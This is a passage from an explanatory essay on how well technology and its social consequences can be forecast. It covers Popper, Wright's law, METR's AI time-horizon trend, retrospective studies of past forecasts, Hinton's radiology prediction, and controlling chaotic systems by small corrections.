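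A Mises Wire article makes a more basic objection. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then by definition nobody knows it now. It is just as true that students don't know the answers to exam questions they can't answer, but this doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper's definition likewise doesn't show that anyone will discover anything new, though the article grants that people probably will, judging by the past.

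The objection is sound but makes little practical difference. Popper needs one more premise, that discoveries will continue to surprise people, and the historical evidence for it is excellent. The premise is slightly awkward for him because it projects a past trend into the future, which he criticised historicists for doing. A defender can reply that predicting surprises is far more modest than predicting the collapse of capitalism.

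The unforeseen knowledge also has to matter to the outcome in question. Let $O$ be an outcome, let $D_1, \dots, D_n$ be the different courses of discovery that a forecaster can think of (including no important discoveries at all), and let $U$ be the case in which something the forecaster has not thought of makes a difference. Then

$$P(O) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(O \mid D_i)\,P(D_i) + P(O \mid U)\,P(U)$$

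Suppose someone in 1900 wants to know the chance that most Londoners will travel to work by rail in 1950. They put the chance of $U$ at 30%, and the cases on the list contribute 56 percentage points to the answer. Since $P(O \mid U)$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 56% and 86%, which is vague but more useful than no forecast.

The range widens with time. If an important unlisted invention has a 3% chance of appearing each year, $P(U)$ is 26% after ten years and 78% after fifty. The range is also wider for some outcomes than for others. A forecast that cheap cars would spread cities outward depended little on later discoveries, but a forecast of how cars would change courtship depended on them more, because the contraceptive pill arrived while cars were still changing how teenagers dated.

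### Wright's law

Popper also accused historicists of confusing laws with trends. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend describes one stretch of history and can stop or reverse when conditions change. He accepted that trends are useful to know about, but denied that they could be a basis for scientific predictions. The costs of technologies are a good test of this view, because some have fallen steadily for decades.

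In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The general rule, Wright's law, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production:

$$C(x) = C_1\,x^{-w}$$

Here $x$ is the number of units made so far, $C_1$ is the cost of the first one and $w$ determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$, so if each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, $w$ is about 0.32. If the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth costs $80, the four-thousandth costs $64 and the millionth costs about $11.

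*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) compares this with a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. The two rules give the same forecast if production grows steadily. For example, if cumulative production grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every three years, and under Wright's law the cost falls by about 7% a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two rules were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, and that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate.

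The difference still matters to governments deciding whether to buy solar panels now or wait. Buying panels speeds up the fall in their cost only if the fall comes from making more of them, rather than from the passage of time.

### How large the errors are

In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues tested six rules of this kind on the costs of 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past year, then compared its forecasts with actual costs in later years. Wright's law forecast best, closely followed by Moore's law. They measured the error as the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual cost. According to their summary, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), the square root of this error grew linearly, typically by 2.5% a year.

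Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used 53 technologies to work out how far a forecast is likely to miss. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it falls by the same amount each year on average but random shocks push it up or down. If $m$ is the number of past yearly changes, $K$ the typical size of a shock and $\tau$ the number of years ahead, and the shocks are independent, the typical error is

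$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

The $\tau$ comes from future shocks, and the $\tau^2/m$ comes from having estimated the average fall from limited data. (Farmer and Lafond allowed a shock in one year to affect the next, which makes the errors larger.) Suppose that the logarithm of cost falls by 0.1 a year, or about 10%, that shocks are also about 10% and that the forecaster has 20 years of data:

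| Years ahead | Forecast cost, as a share of today's | Typical range | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82–100% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 37% | 25–54% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 14% | 7–25% | 0.90 |

In the last column, which uses squared error on the logarithmic scale, the forecast's advantage over "no change" grows with time, whereas a weather forecast's advantage shrinks. The forecast range widens, but the trend moves the cost away from today's level faster than the shocks add uncertainty. As long as the trend continues, this looks much more like noise than chaos.

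A technical trend does not always continue. The construction cost of coal-fired power stations in the United States fell from 1902 to about 1970 and then rose for two decades, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*. Researchers are also more likely to have long cost records for technologies that succeeded, which probably makes progress look more regular than it is. Popper was right that a trend is not guaranteed to continue. But he was too strict in denying that trends have any scientific use, since Farmer and Lafond could test their error formula on dozens of technologies.

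### Moore's law and the industry's roadmap

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and forecast that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. An Intel chip from 1971 had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years for fifty years gives 77 billion, and an Apple chip from 2021 had 57 billion.

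This forecast came true partly because the industry planned around it. A chipmaker cannot print smaller transistors until other companies sell suitable light sources, lenses and chemicals, and those companies won't develop them unless they expect chipmakers to buy them. From the early 1990s until 2016, the industry published shared roadmaps that listed the features chips would need and when. Each company could then plan assuming the others would be ready.

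The later roadmaps marked some targets in red to show that nobody yet knew how to manufacture chips that met them. The engineers knew exactly what the missing inventions had to achieve and by when, though they could not describe the inventions themselves.

Engineers' guesses about particular inventions were less reliable than the trend toward smaller transistors. They expected to print chips with extreme ultraviolet light by the mid-2000s, but large-scale production with it began only around 2019. In the meantime, they kept making transistors smaller by other methods, such as putting water between the lens and the chip. The trend could continue because there were several ways to reach the next target, so a forecaster did not need to know which one would work.

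### The changing trend in AI time horizons

Researchers have found a similar trend in AI, although it is shorter and less steady. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. For some tasks it has only estimates.
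2. An AI system attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this chance is 50%.

The fitted curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines on longer tasks. With $\beta = 1$, a system with a two-hour horizon completes 30-minute tasks 80% of the time. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the system works for two hours, since it is usually several times faster than a person.

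In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added new tasks, removed some faulty ones and recalculated the trend:

| AI models included | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

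Progress had sped up on both sets of tasks, but the choice of tasks clearly affected the result. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so a forecaster who trusted the seven-month trend would have predicted roughly seven hours for November 2026. That forecast would have been right about the direction but off by almost two doublings. The new tasks explain some of the gap, and changes in how companies train AI probably explain more. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is training by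 trial and reward and works best when a computer can check the answer. Popper's warning applies here because the trend depended on methods that researchers were still inventing.

People who knew the trend well found it hard to extend even by a year. On 14 January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later a new model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. But the November figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, although it came from different tasks.

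AI models' time horizons are less certain than the rate at which they grow. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. This always changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

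Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor also adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the past growth in time horizons may have come from crossing this easier range, which would not help models with longer tasks.

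### From a capability to its uses

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

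*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success with data on the work AI does inside companies. The horizons implied by METR's curve were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from scores on another index, so the exact ratios are doubtful. The comparison does not refute METR's trend, because the companies' tasks were different and messier. But someone who took the horizon as a direct measure of useful work would have expected far too much of AI.

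A technical trend is most helpful when people already know what they want to do with a technology. Suppose a use of batteries becomes profitable once they cost a quarter of today's price. If the price fell by about 10% a year, as in the earlier example, it would reach that level in about 14 years, give or take five.

A cost trend does not help predict uses that nobody has thought of. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* notes that the cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well for a time. In the car's early years, a forecaster with the right formula might have estimated when ordinary workers could afford one. But the formula could not have predicted the drive-in cinema, which Richard Hollingshead patented in 1933, 25 years after the first Model T. Like MacIntyre's forecaster, who invented the wheel by predicting it, anyone who had described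 the drive-in in detail in 1908 would have invented it.

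## How forecasts of technology's effects on society have turned out

Several researchers have checked which old forecasts about technology came true. Most checked forecasts that a machine would exist by a certain date. Fewer have checked forecasts of what machines would do to society, partly because it is harder to agree on whether those came true.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional forecasting. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list against what had happened.

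Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that eight experts from industry and universities separately rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), with 2 meaning "Okay". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to people's homes and the many uses of lasers, and their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

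When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, those about computers and communication were about 80% correct, and no other field did better than about 50%. He thought this was because computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. But according to *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), anyone who projected the past pace of progress in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more progress than occurred. The same article mentions automated grocery stores, which had become technically feasible but which shoppers did not want, so a forecaster could have been right about the technology and still wrong about how widely it would spread.

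Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. It is not obvious what they meant by this, but Muehlhauser found a clue in a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of $5/6$, or 83%, so they must have thought the 100 innovations more likely than that. If they gave each one a 90% chance, their Brier score was

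$$0.45 \times (1 - 0.9)^2 + 0.55 \times (0 - 0.9)^2 = 0.45$$

Someone who knew nothing and gave every innovation a 50% chance would have scored better, at 0.25. In Kahn and Wiener's defence, they also wrote that the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much better record in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts of what armies would have by 2020. The forecasts came from five works from around the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a war novel by an Army intelligence officer.

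Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts in their own fields, with at least four judges for each forecast. A forecast counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, engineers had tested a finished system, a company was selling one or an armed force was using one, even as an experiment. The judges could also give partial marks. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti went with the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average mark was 0.76 out of 1.

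Forecasts about information technology were the most accurate, as in Albright's study. Those for sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Forecasts about weapons that fire at visible targets, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns, averaged only 0.50.

Kott and Perconti probably affected these marks by leaving out vague forecasts and rewriting cautious ones as firm, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". They also could not count the technologies that all five works had missed, which they call a more profound limitation. Such omissions matter because an army that prepared for every forecast weapon could still lose to one that was not forecast.

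They chose not to score how widely armies adopted each technology or what difference it made, because both depend on whether a war breaks out. This is reasonable for a laboratory deciding what to research, but it means the 0.76 covers only forecasts of performance.

### Why the success rates differ so much

An earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti discuss, found that only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead were successful. Much of the difference from Kott and Perconti's result probably comes from the scoring rule. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the gap between the predicted date and the actual date was at most 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, if someone in 1995 forecast a new sensor for 2020, the margin would be 7.5 years. If the sensor arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail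 under this rule because the sensor came too early, but it would succeed under Kott and Perconti's rule because the sensor existed by 2020.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30% margin to forecasts on many subjects, all made at least ten years ahead. She found no sign that accuracy fell further beyond ten years. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 36% after that. Events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later. Twelve of 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* were right, a slightly lower share than in Albright's study, though the two studies used different sets of forecasts.

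The success rate varied more by subject:

| Subject of the forecast | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 19% |

The economic forecasts may have done worse partly because of the methods used, rather than entirely because they depend more on people's choices. Just over half of them came from scenarios and games, which did worse than extending trends in the study as a whole.

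### What a success rate leaves out

Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed studies like these in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had commissioned Mullins's study to find out how far it could trust long-range forecasts.

Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to check. A 1964 report included the forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether it came true depends on how accurate a reliable forecast has to be, and how many days ahead. In the same report, Mullins found a forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, which is puzzling because the bazooka had existed since 1942. Even clear forecasts can be impossible to check if nobody kept the right statistics. Of the 761 forecasts Mullins considered specific enough to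 assess, she could verify only 435.

Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The most serious problem, though, is the missing benchmark. If we put Kott and Perconti's result into the usual formula, then

$$\text{skill} = \frac{0.76 - A_{\text{benchmark}}}{1 - A_{\text{benchmark}}}$$

where $A_{\text{benchmark}}$ is the mark that a simple method would have earned on the same 81 statements. If a well-informed person guessing quickly in the 1990s would have scored 0.5, the skill is 0.52. If that person would have scored 0.7, it is 0.2, and above 0.76 it is negative. Nobody asked such a person at the time, so the skill is unknown. Mullins did compare her forecasts with random guesses, and they did better, but Muehlhauser did not find that comparison convincing.

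He also complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing failures. Famous forecasts are a particularly bad sample, because people repeat the prophetic and the ridiculous ones and forget the rest. If 1,000 writers each made ten forecasts by tossing a coin, about eleven would get nine or ten right, and their books might well be the ones that stayed in print.

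The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, checked dozens of predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* and judged about 80% at least partly right and 60% extremely accurate. The predictions included social consequences, such as the growth of huge metropolitan areas, although Wells expected New York's to reach 40 million people and it had about 19 million when Crabtree's assessment appeared. Wells almost certainly did better than chance, but we can't judge from his score how well writers in 1901 forecast in general, since we still read him partly because he did well.

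### What people expected of the telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool avoided some of this bias by collecting all sorts of forecasts about a single invention. His 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone* covers predictions of the telephone's effects on society made from its invention in 1876 until about the Second World War. Elon University's *1870s* summarises many of them. People said the telephone would strengthen democracy, let people move out of cities, take business from the post office, reduce loneliness, help the police, help criminals and bring about world peace. John J. Carty, an engineer at the telephone company AT&T, expected a world telephone system to join everyone into "one brotherhood".

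Pool did not give an overall success rate for these forecasts. According to *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), his main finding was that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together, and that few people did so. Alexander Graham Bell did. In an 1878 letter to the organisers of a London telephone company, he described wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office, and later between cities. Journalists and reformers made the forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime, not the people building telephone systems or experts on policing.

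Many forecasts of the telephone's spread were too cautious. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes how William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, turned down Bell's patents for $100,000 in 1876. Western Union had more than 7,000 offices, and its traffic had more than quadrupled in ten years. Elisha Gray, who nearly beat Bell to the patent, had written a year earlier that the talking telegraph had no commercial value at present. In 1878 the chief engineer of the British Post Office thought Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. By 1910 Bell's system had 5.8 million telephones. These men understood the telephone as well as almost anyone, but they misjudged how many people would want one.

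Forecasts of the social consequences are much harder to judge. Pool thought that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". The telephone reduced privacy, because operators and neighbours on shared lines could listen to calls, but it also increased privacy, because people could settle things without writing them down or receiving a visitor. To judge the forecast that the telephone would reduce privacy, we would have to know how much privacy people would have had without it. People did move out of cities, as forecast, but they also had trams and cars, so we would have to know how many would have moved without the telephone.

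### Whether social consequences are the hardest to forecast

The most direct evidence comes from *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Expertise hardly helped, and people with specific knowledge of a subject did no better than others.

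The historian Jill Lepore reached a similar conclusion about a set of forecasts made in 1968. Most of the machines people expected now exist, she wrote, but most of them have had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated" (quoted in The Frailest Thing, *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*, 2018). J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, for instance, correctly predicted that people would send pictures and text and operate distant computers on an enormous scale, but said he could not guess what this would do to the world. Lepore was giving a historian's impression and did not score the forecasts, but she thought Pool, one of the contributors, had been among the more prescient.

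This result is unsurprising because a forecast of consequences usually depends on several other forecasts. A forecaster might have an 80% chance of being right that a machine will work, a 60% chance of being right about its spread if it does, and a 50% chance of being right about its effects if it spreads as expected. The chance of getting all three right is then $0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5$, or 24%. A forecaster can also get the consequence right for the wrong reason, for example if he expected cars to create suburbs and trams did so instead.

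Forecasts of how technologies spread seem to fall somewhere in between, but the evidence is patchy. TechCast, a forecasting project, predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. According to Kott and Perconti, its ten-year forecasts were off by about one to three years on average, though the project's own experts apparently decided when a technology had reached that level. Other forecasts correctly predicted that a technology would spread but were decades off on the timing. *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of MIT researchers who expected in the 1960s that computer utilities, the forerunners of cloud computing, would be common by the 1980s, which was about 30 years too early.

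Andrews suggests in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that adoption is often slow because a new machine rarely just replaces an old one. People also have to learn new habits and attach new meanings to it. For example, someone who buys an electric car has to plan journeys around its range, and may have thought of a noisy engine as part of what makes a pickup truck rugged.

Social consequences are probably the hardest to forecast, but researchers have also scored forecasts of them least. Albright scored forecasts of the technologies themselves, as did Kott and Perconti. Mullins had no separate category for the effects of technology. Book and Frontani collected 244 predictions about the internet from 1993–95, many of them about democracy, schools and work, and sorted them by theme without marking them right or wrong. The remaining evidence is Wise's comparison, which ends in 1940,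 and many anecdotes. This is enough to justify distrusting a confident forecast of social consequences, but not to say how often such forecasts fail.

### Uses that designers did not intend

In *Technology and Prognostic Predicaments*, the philosopher Don Ihde (1999) gives a reason why knowing a machine well may not help people predict its effects. He uses the term "designer fallacy" for the belief that the designer's intention determines what a technology is for, and compares it with the mistake of thinking that a poem can only mean what the poet intended. A hammer's design suits it to driving nails, but nothing in the design stops people from using it as a paperweight, a work of art or a murder weapon.

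The intended use is still the main one in these examples, but in others it nearly disappeared. According to Ihde, inventors designed the typewriter to help people with poor sight, and the telephone as a sort of hearing aid, before offices took up both. The telephone was also used for broadcasting. American Heritage describes a service that Theodore Puskas started in Hungary in 1893, which sent news, share prices, concerts and lectures by telephone to more than 6,000 subscribers. To many people at the time, this looked like the telephone's future. Radio later proved better for broadcasting, so anyone forecasting the telephone's uses in 1893 would have had to foresee radio too.

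Ihde calls this openness "multistability", though he accepts that a technology's design still favours some uses over others. He also distinguishes new uses from side effects, which can appear even when people use a machine as intended. The historian Edward Tenner, whom Ihde cites, found that automatic alarms in Philadelphia had called the police 157,000 times in three years, and only 3,000 of the calls were real. Answering the false ones took up the time of 58 full-time officers, who might have been preventing crime elsewhere.

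This is a good argument against forecasting consequences from a blueprint, but Ihde goes further and writes that clear prediction may be impossible. Almost every object has odd uses, such as a hammer used as a paperweight, and a forecaster can ignore most of them. A forecaster needs to know which unintended uses will become common, and Ihde offers no way to tell cases like the typewriter from cases like the hammer in advance. Andrews also points out that people can expect a consequence without intending it. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller does not want the patient to become drowsy, but still warns the patient not to drive.

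A technology's harmful side effects can take a long time to become clear, as they did with X-rays. Early X-ray images could need exposures of more than an hour, and some doctors used long exposures to treat acne. By 1911 there were documented cases of burns, cancers and deaths. According to a history of medical imaging that Ihde cites, almost everyone at one table at a 1920 meeting of radiologists was missing a hand and could not cut the chicken they were served.

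### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and that radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

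Hinton had combined a forecast of performance with a forecast about jobs. The forecast of performance was partly right, since AI can now match or beat radiologists at some specific tasks. But radiologists do more than read images. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which reading took up 36% of their time, and they spent the rest on things like talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If a task takes up a share $s$ of a job and AI makes it $k$ times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, then the same worker can do

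$$\frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

times as much. With $s = 0.36$, even an AI that read every scan instantly would let a radiologist handle only about 1.6 times as many patients. If quicker reading then led doctors to order 1.6 times as many scans, hospitals would need just as many radiologists as before. Hospitals also have to deal with regulators, insurers and the question of who is responsible for a missed tumour. A forecaster could have known most of this in 2016, so it is a poor example of inherent unpredictability. It is a better example of what Pool found about the telephone, that forecasters often think about the machine and forget the market.

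Hinton's ten years have passed, so his forecast about training was wrong. AI could still reduce the number of radiologists, and someone who made the same forecast for 2040 might be right.

### Forecasts of AI progress that were too cautious

By contrast, forecasts of what AI could do have often been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of many events, including advances in AI. In 2025 it checked the results and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July of that year, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system doing so by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI experts had put it at 8.6%.

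One surprise is weak evidence against a probability of 8.6%, but both groups also underestimated scores on several standard AI tests, so bad luck is a less likely explanation. The experts came closer than the superforecasters, who tend to expect little change.

Earlier forecasters of AI erred in both directions. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom the RAND Corporation hired in the 1960s to assess AI research, was right that it was falling short of its promises. But Ihde notes that his arguments in effect ruled out a machine like IBM's chess computer, which beat the world champion in 1997. Alan Turing was too bold, at least about timing. In 1950 he expected that by about 2000 a computer could pass as human in five minutes of typed conversation at least 30% of the time. According to a retrospective in Communications of the ACM, the language systems of 2012 were still nowhere near doing so. In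 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who talked to a chatbot and a human for five minutes picked the chatbot as the human 73% of the time. Turing's forecast was a failure in 2012 but looks rather impressive now, which is another reason to be careful with a success rate calculated on a single date.

### More code, but not much more software

By 2026, programming was probably the best place to measure how quickly AI's abilities turn into effects outside the laboratory, because programmers had taken up AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

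Someone could have correctly forecast the jump in coding, perhaps from METR's trend, and still overestimated the effect on releases about sixfold by assuming that releases would grow in proportion. The formula for radiologists may explain this. If writing code is a little over a third of the work of releasing software, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by about 30%, because people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and agree to publish it. The study does not prove this explanation, since programmers may also be producing more code that nobody needs.

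If checking and deciding are holding releases back, releases could rise quickly once AI speeds up those steps too. Downloads, however, depend on whether people want more software and have time to use it, which faster programming does not change.

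## Steering technology by correction instead of forecast

People steer many things they can't forecast far ahead. A cyclist can't predict where the front wheel will point in a minute, but stays upright by correcting each wobble. If people can steer technologies in the same way, a society needs to notice social consequences early enough to change course, rather than foresee them decades ahead.

### Von Neumann's plan for the weather

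Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann was running one of the first computer projects, in Princeton, where Charney led a group of meteorologists who used the machine. In a lecture that the physicist Freeman Dyson attended, von Neumann said a computer would divide the atmosphere into stable regions, which people could predict, and unstable regions, which they could control. A small push has a large effect on unstable air, so aeroplanes carrying smoke generators could stop a hurricane from forming by warming or cooling the right patch of air. Von Neumann expected powerful enough computers within ten years, and routine control of the weather soon afterwards.

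Dyson blamed the plan's failure on chaos, which von Neumann did not know about. Dubé and Després report in *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (2000) that Dyson argued in 1985 that a small push only moves a chaotic system onto another chaotic path, just as unpredictable. Someone who diverted a hurricane would not know where it would go.

American attempts to weaken hurricanes by seeding them ran into a more basic difficulty. Hurricanes also weaken on their own, so a few trials could not show what the seeding had done. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) describes how an aircraft took eight canisters of silver iodide into Hurricane Esther in September 1961. A second aircraft then measured less energy in the winds near the storm's centre. But Project Stormfury, which tested the idea until 1981, never confirmed that seeding weakens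 hurricanes.

### Von Neumann on technology

In his 1955 *Fortune* essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann turned to technology in general. He still expected people to control the climate within a few decades, for example by spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over polar ice to make the ice absorb sunlight and melt. He thought the main difficulty would be predicting the effects in detail, and that meteorologists were close to solving it.

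Von Neumann was much less confident about predicting society. He wrote that new technologies transform political and social relationships, and that most first guesses about how they will do so are wrong. Some of his own guesses support this, such as his suggestion that energy might be free within a few decades. He also rejected banning dangerous technologies, because useful and harmful techniques are too close together to separate, and a ban would have to cover the whole world. The only safeguard he could see was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made from day to day or year to year.

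So von Neumann wanted to use detailed predictions to steer the weather, but to steer technology largely without them. He did not explain how anyone would know whether a small decision was correct.

### How small corrections can hold a chaotic system

In 1990 three researchers at the University of Maryland showed that a series of pushes, each based on a new measurement, can hold a chaotic system where someone wants it. Dyson was right that a single push leads only to another chaotic path, but he had been too pessimistic about control.

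The method relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically has infinitely many unstable cycles, which are patterns that would repeat for ever if nothing disturbed them. The system keeps wandering close to one of these cycles, following it for a while and drifting away. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, explain how to keep it there:

1. Record the system's behaviour and find a cycle that would be useful.
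2. Measure how quickly the system drifts away from that cycle, and how a small change to one adjustable setting affects its next step.
3. Wait until the system comes close to the cycle by itself.
4. At every step, measure the deviation and change the setting just enough to cancel it.

Dubé and Després give a simple version for a system with one variable. Let $x_n$ be its state at step $n$, $x^*$ the value to hold it at, and $p_n$ the adjustable setting, which is normally $p_0$. Close to the target,

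$$x_{n+1} - x^* \approx U(x_n - x^*) + V(p_n - p_0)$$

where $U$ is the factor by which a deviation grows in one step and $V$ is the effect of changing the setting. To make the next deviation zero, the controller chooses

$$p_n - p_0 = -\frac{U}{V}(x_n - x^*)$$

Dubé and Després tested this on the logistic map, $x_{n+1} = r x_n(1 - x_n)$, which biologists use as a simple model of an animal population. Let $x$ be the number of insects in a wood, as a share of the most the wood can hold, and let $r$ be their growth rate. At $r = 3.8$ the population varies chaotically from year to year. A population of about 0.737 would in theory stay the same, but a small deviation from it grows by a factor of 1.8 each year and changes direction, so $U = -1.8$. $V$ is about 0.19. If a count gives 0.740, the formula sets the next year's growth rate at 3.83, less than 1% above normal, which a little extra food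 might achieve.

| Year | Population without corrections | Population with yearly corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.737 |
| 2 | 0.747 | 0.737 |
| 4 | 0.769 | 0.737 |
| 6 | 0.834 | 0.737 |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.737 |

After the first year the corrections are tiny because little deviation remains. The controller doesn't need a forecast for year 8, or even the equation, because it can estimate $U$ and $V$ from past measurements.

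Ott and colleagues point out that chaos helps here, because small adjustments to a chaotic system let the controller choose among many different cycles, whereas in a system that is not chaotic they produce only small changes. Physicists confirmed the method the same year with a magnetic ribbon, which they switched from one cycle to another at will. Dubé and Després list later applications to lasers, chemical reactions and irregular heartbeats, as well as to finance, which they mark "not confirmed!"

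The method has limits even in a laboratory. The controller may have to wait a long time for the system to get close to the chosen cycle. In the example Ott and colleagues tested, their formula implies that cutting the largest permitted correction to a tenth makes the average wait about 15 times longer. A large random disturbance can knock the system away from the cycle and restart the wait, so the method is useless if such disturbances are frequent. The method can also hold a system only to patterns it already has.

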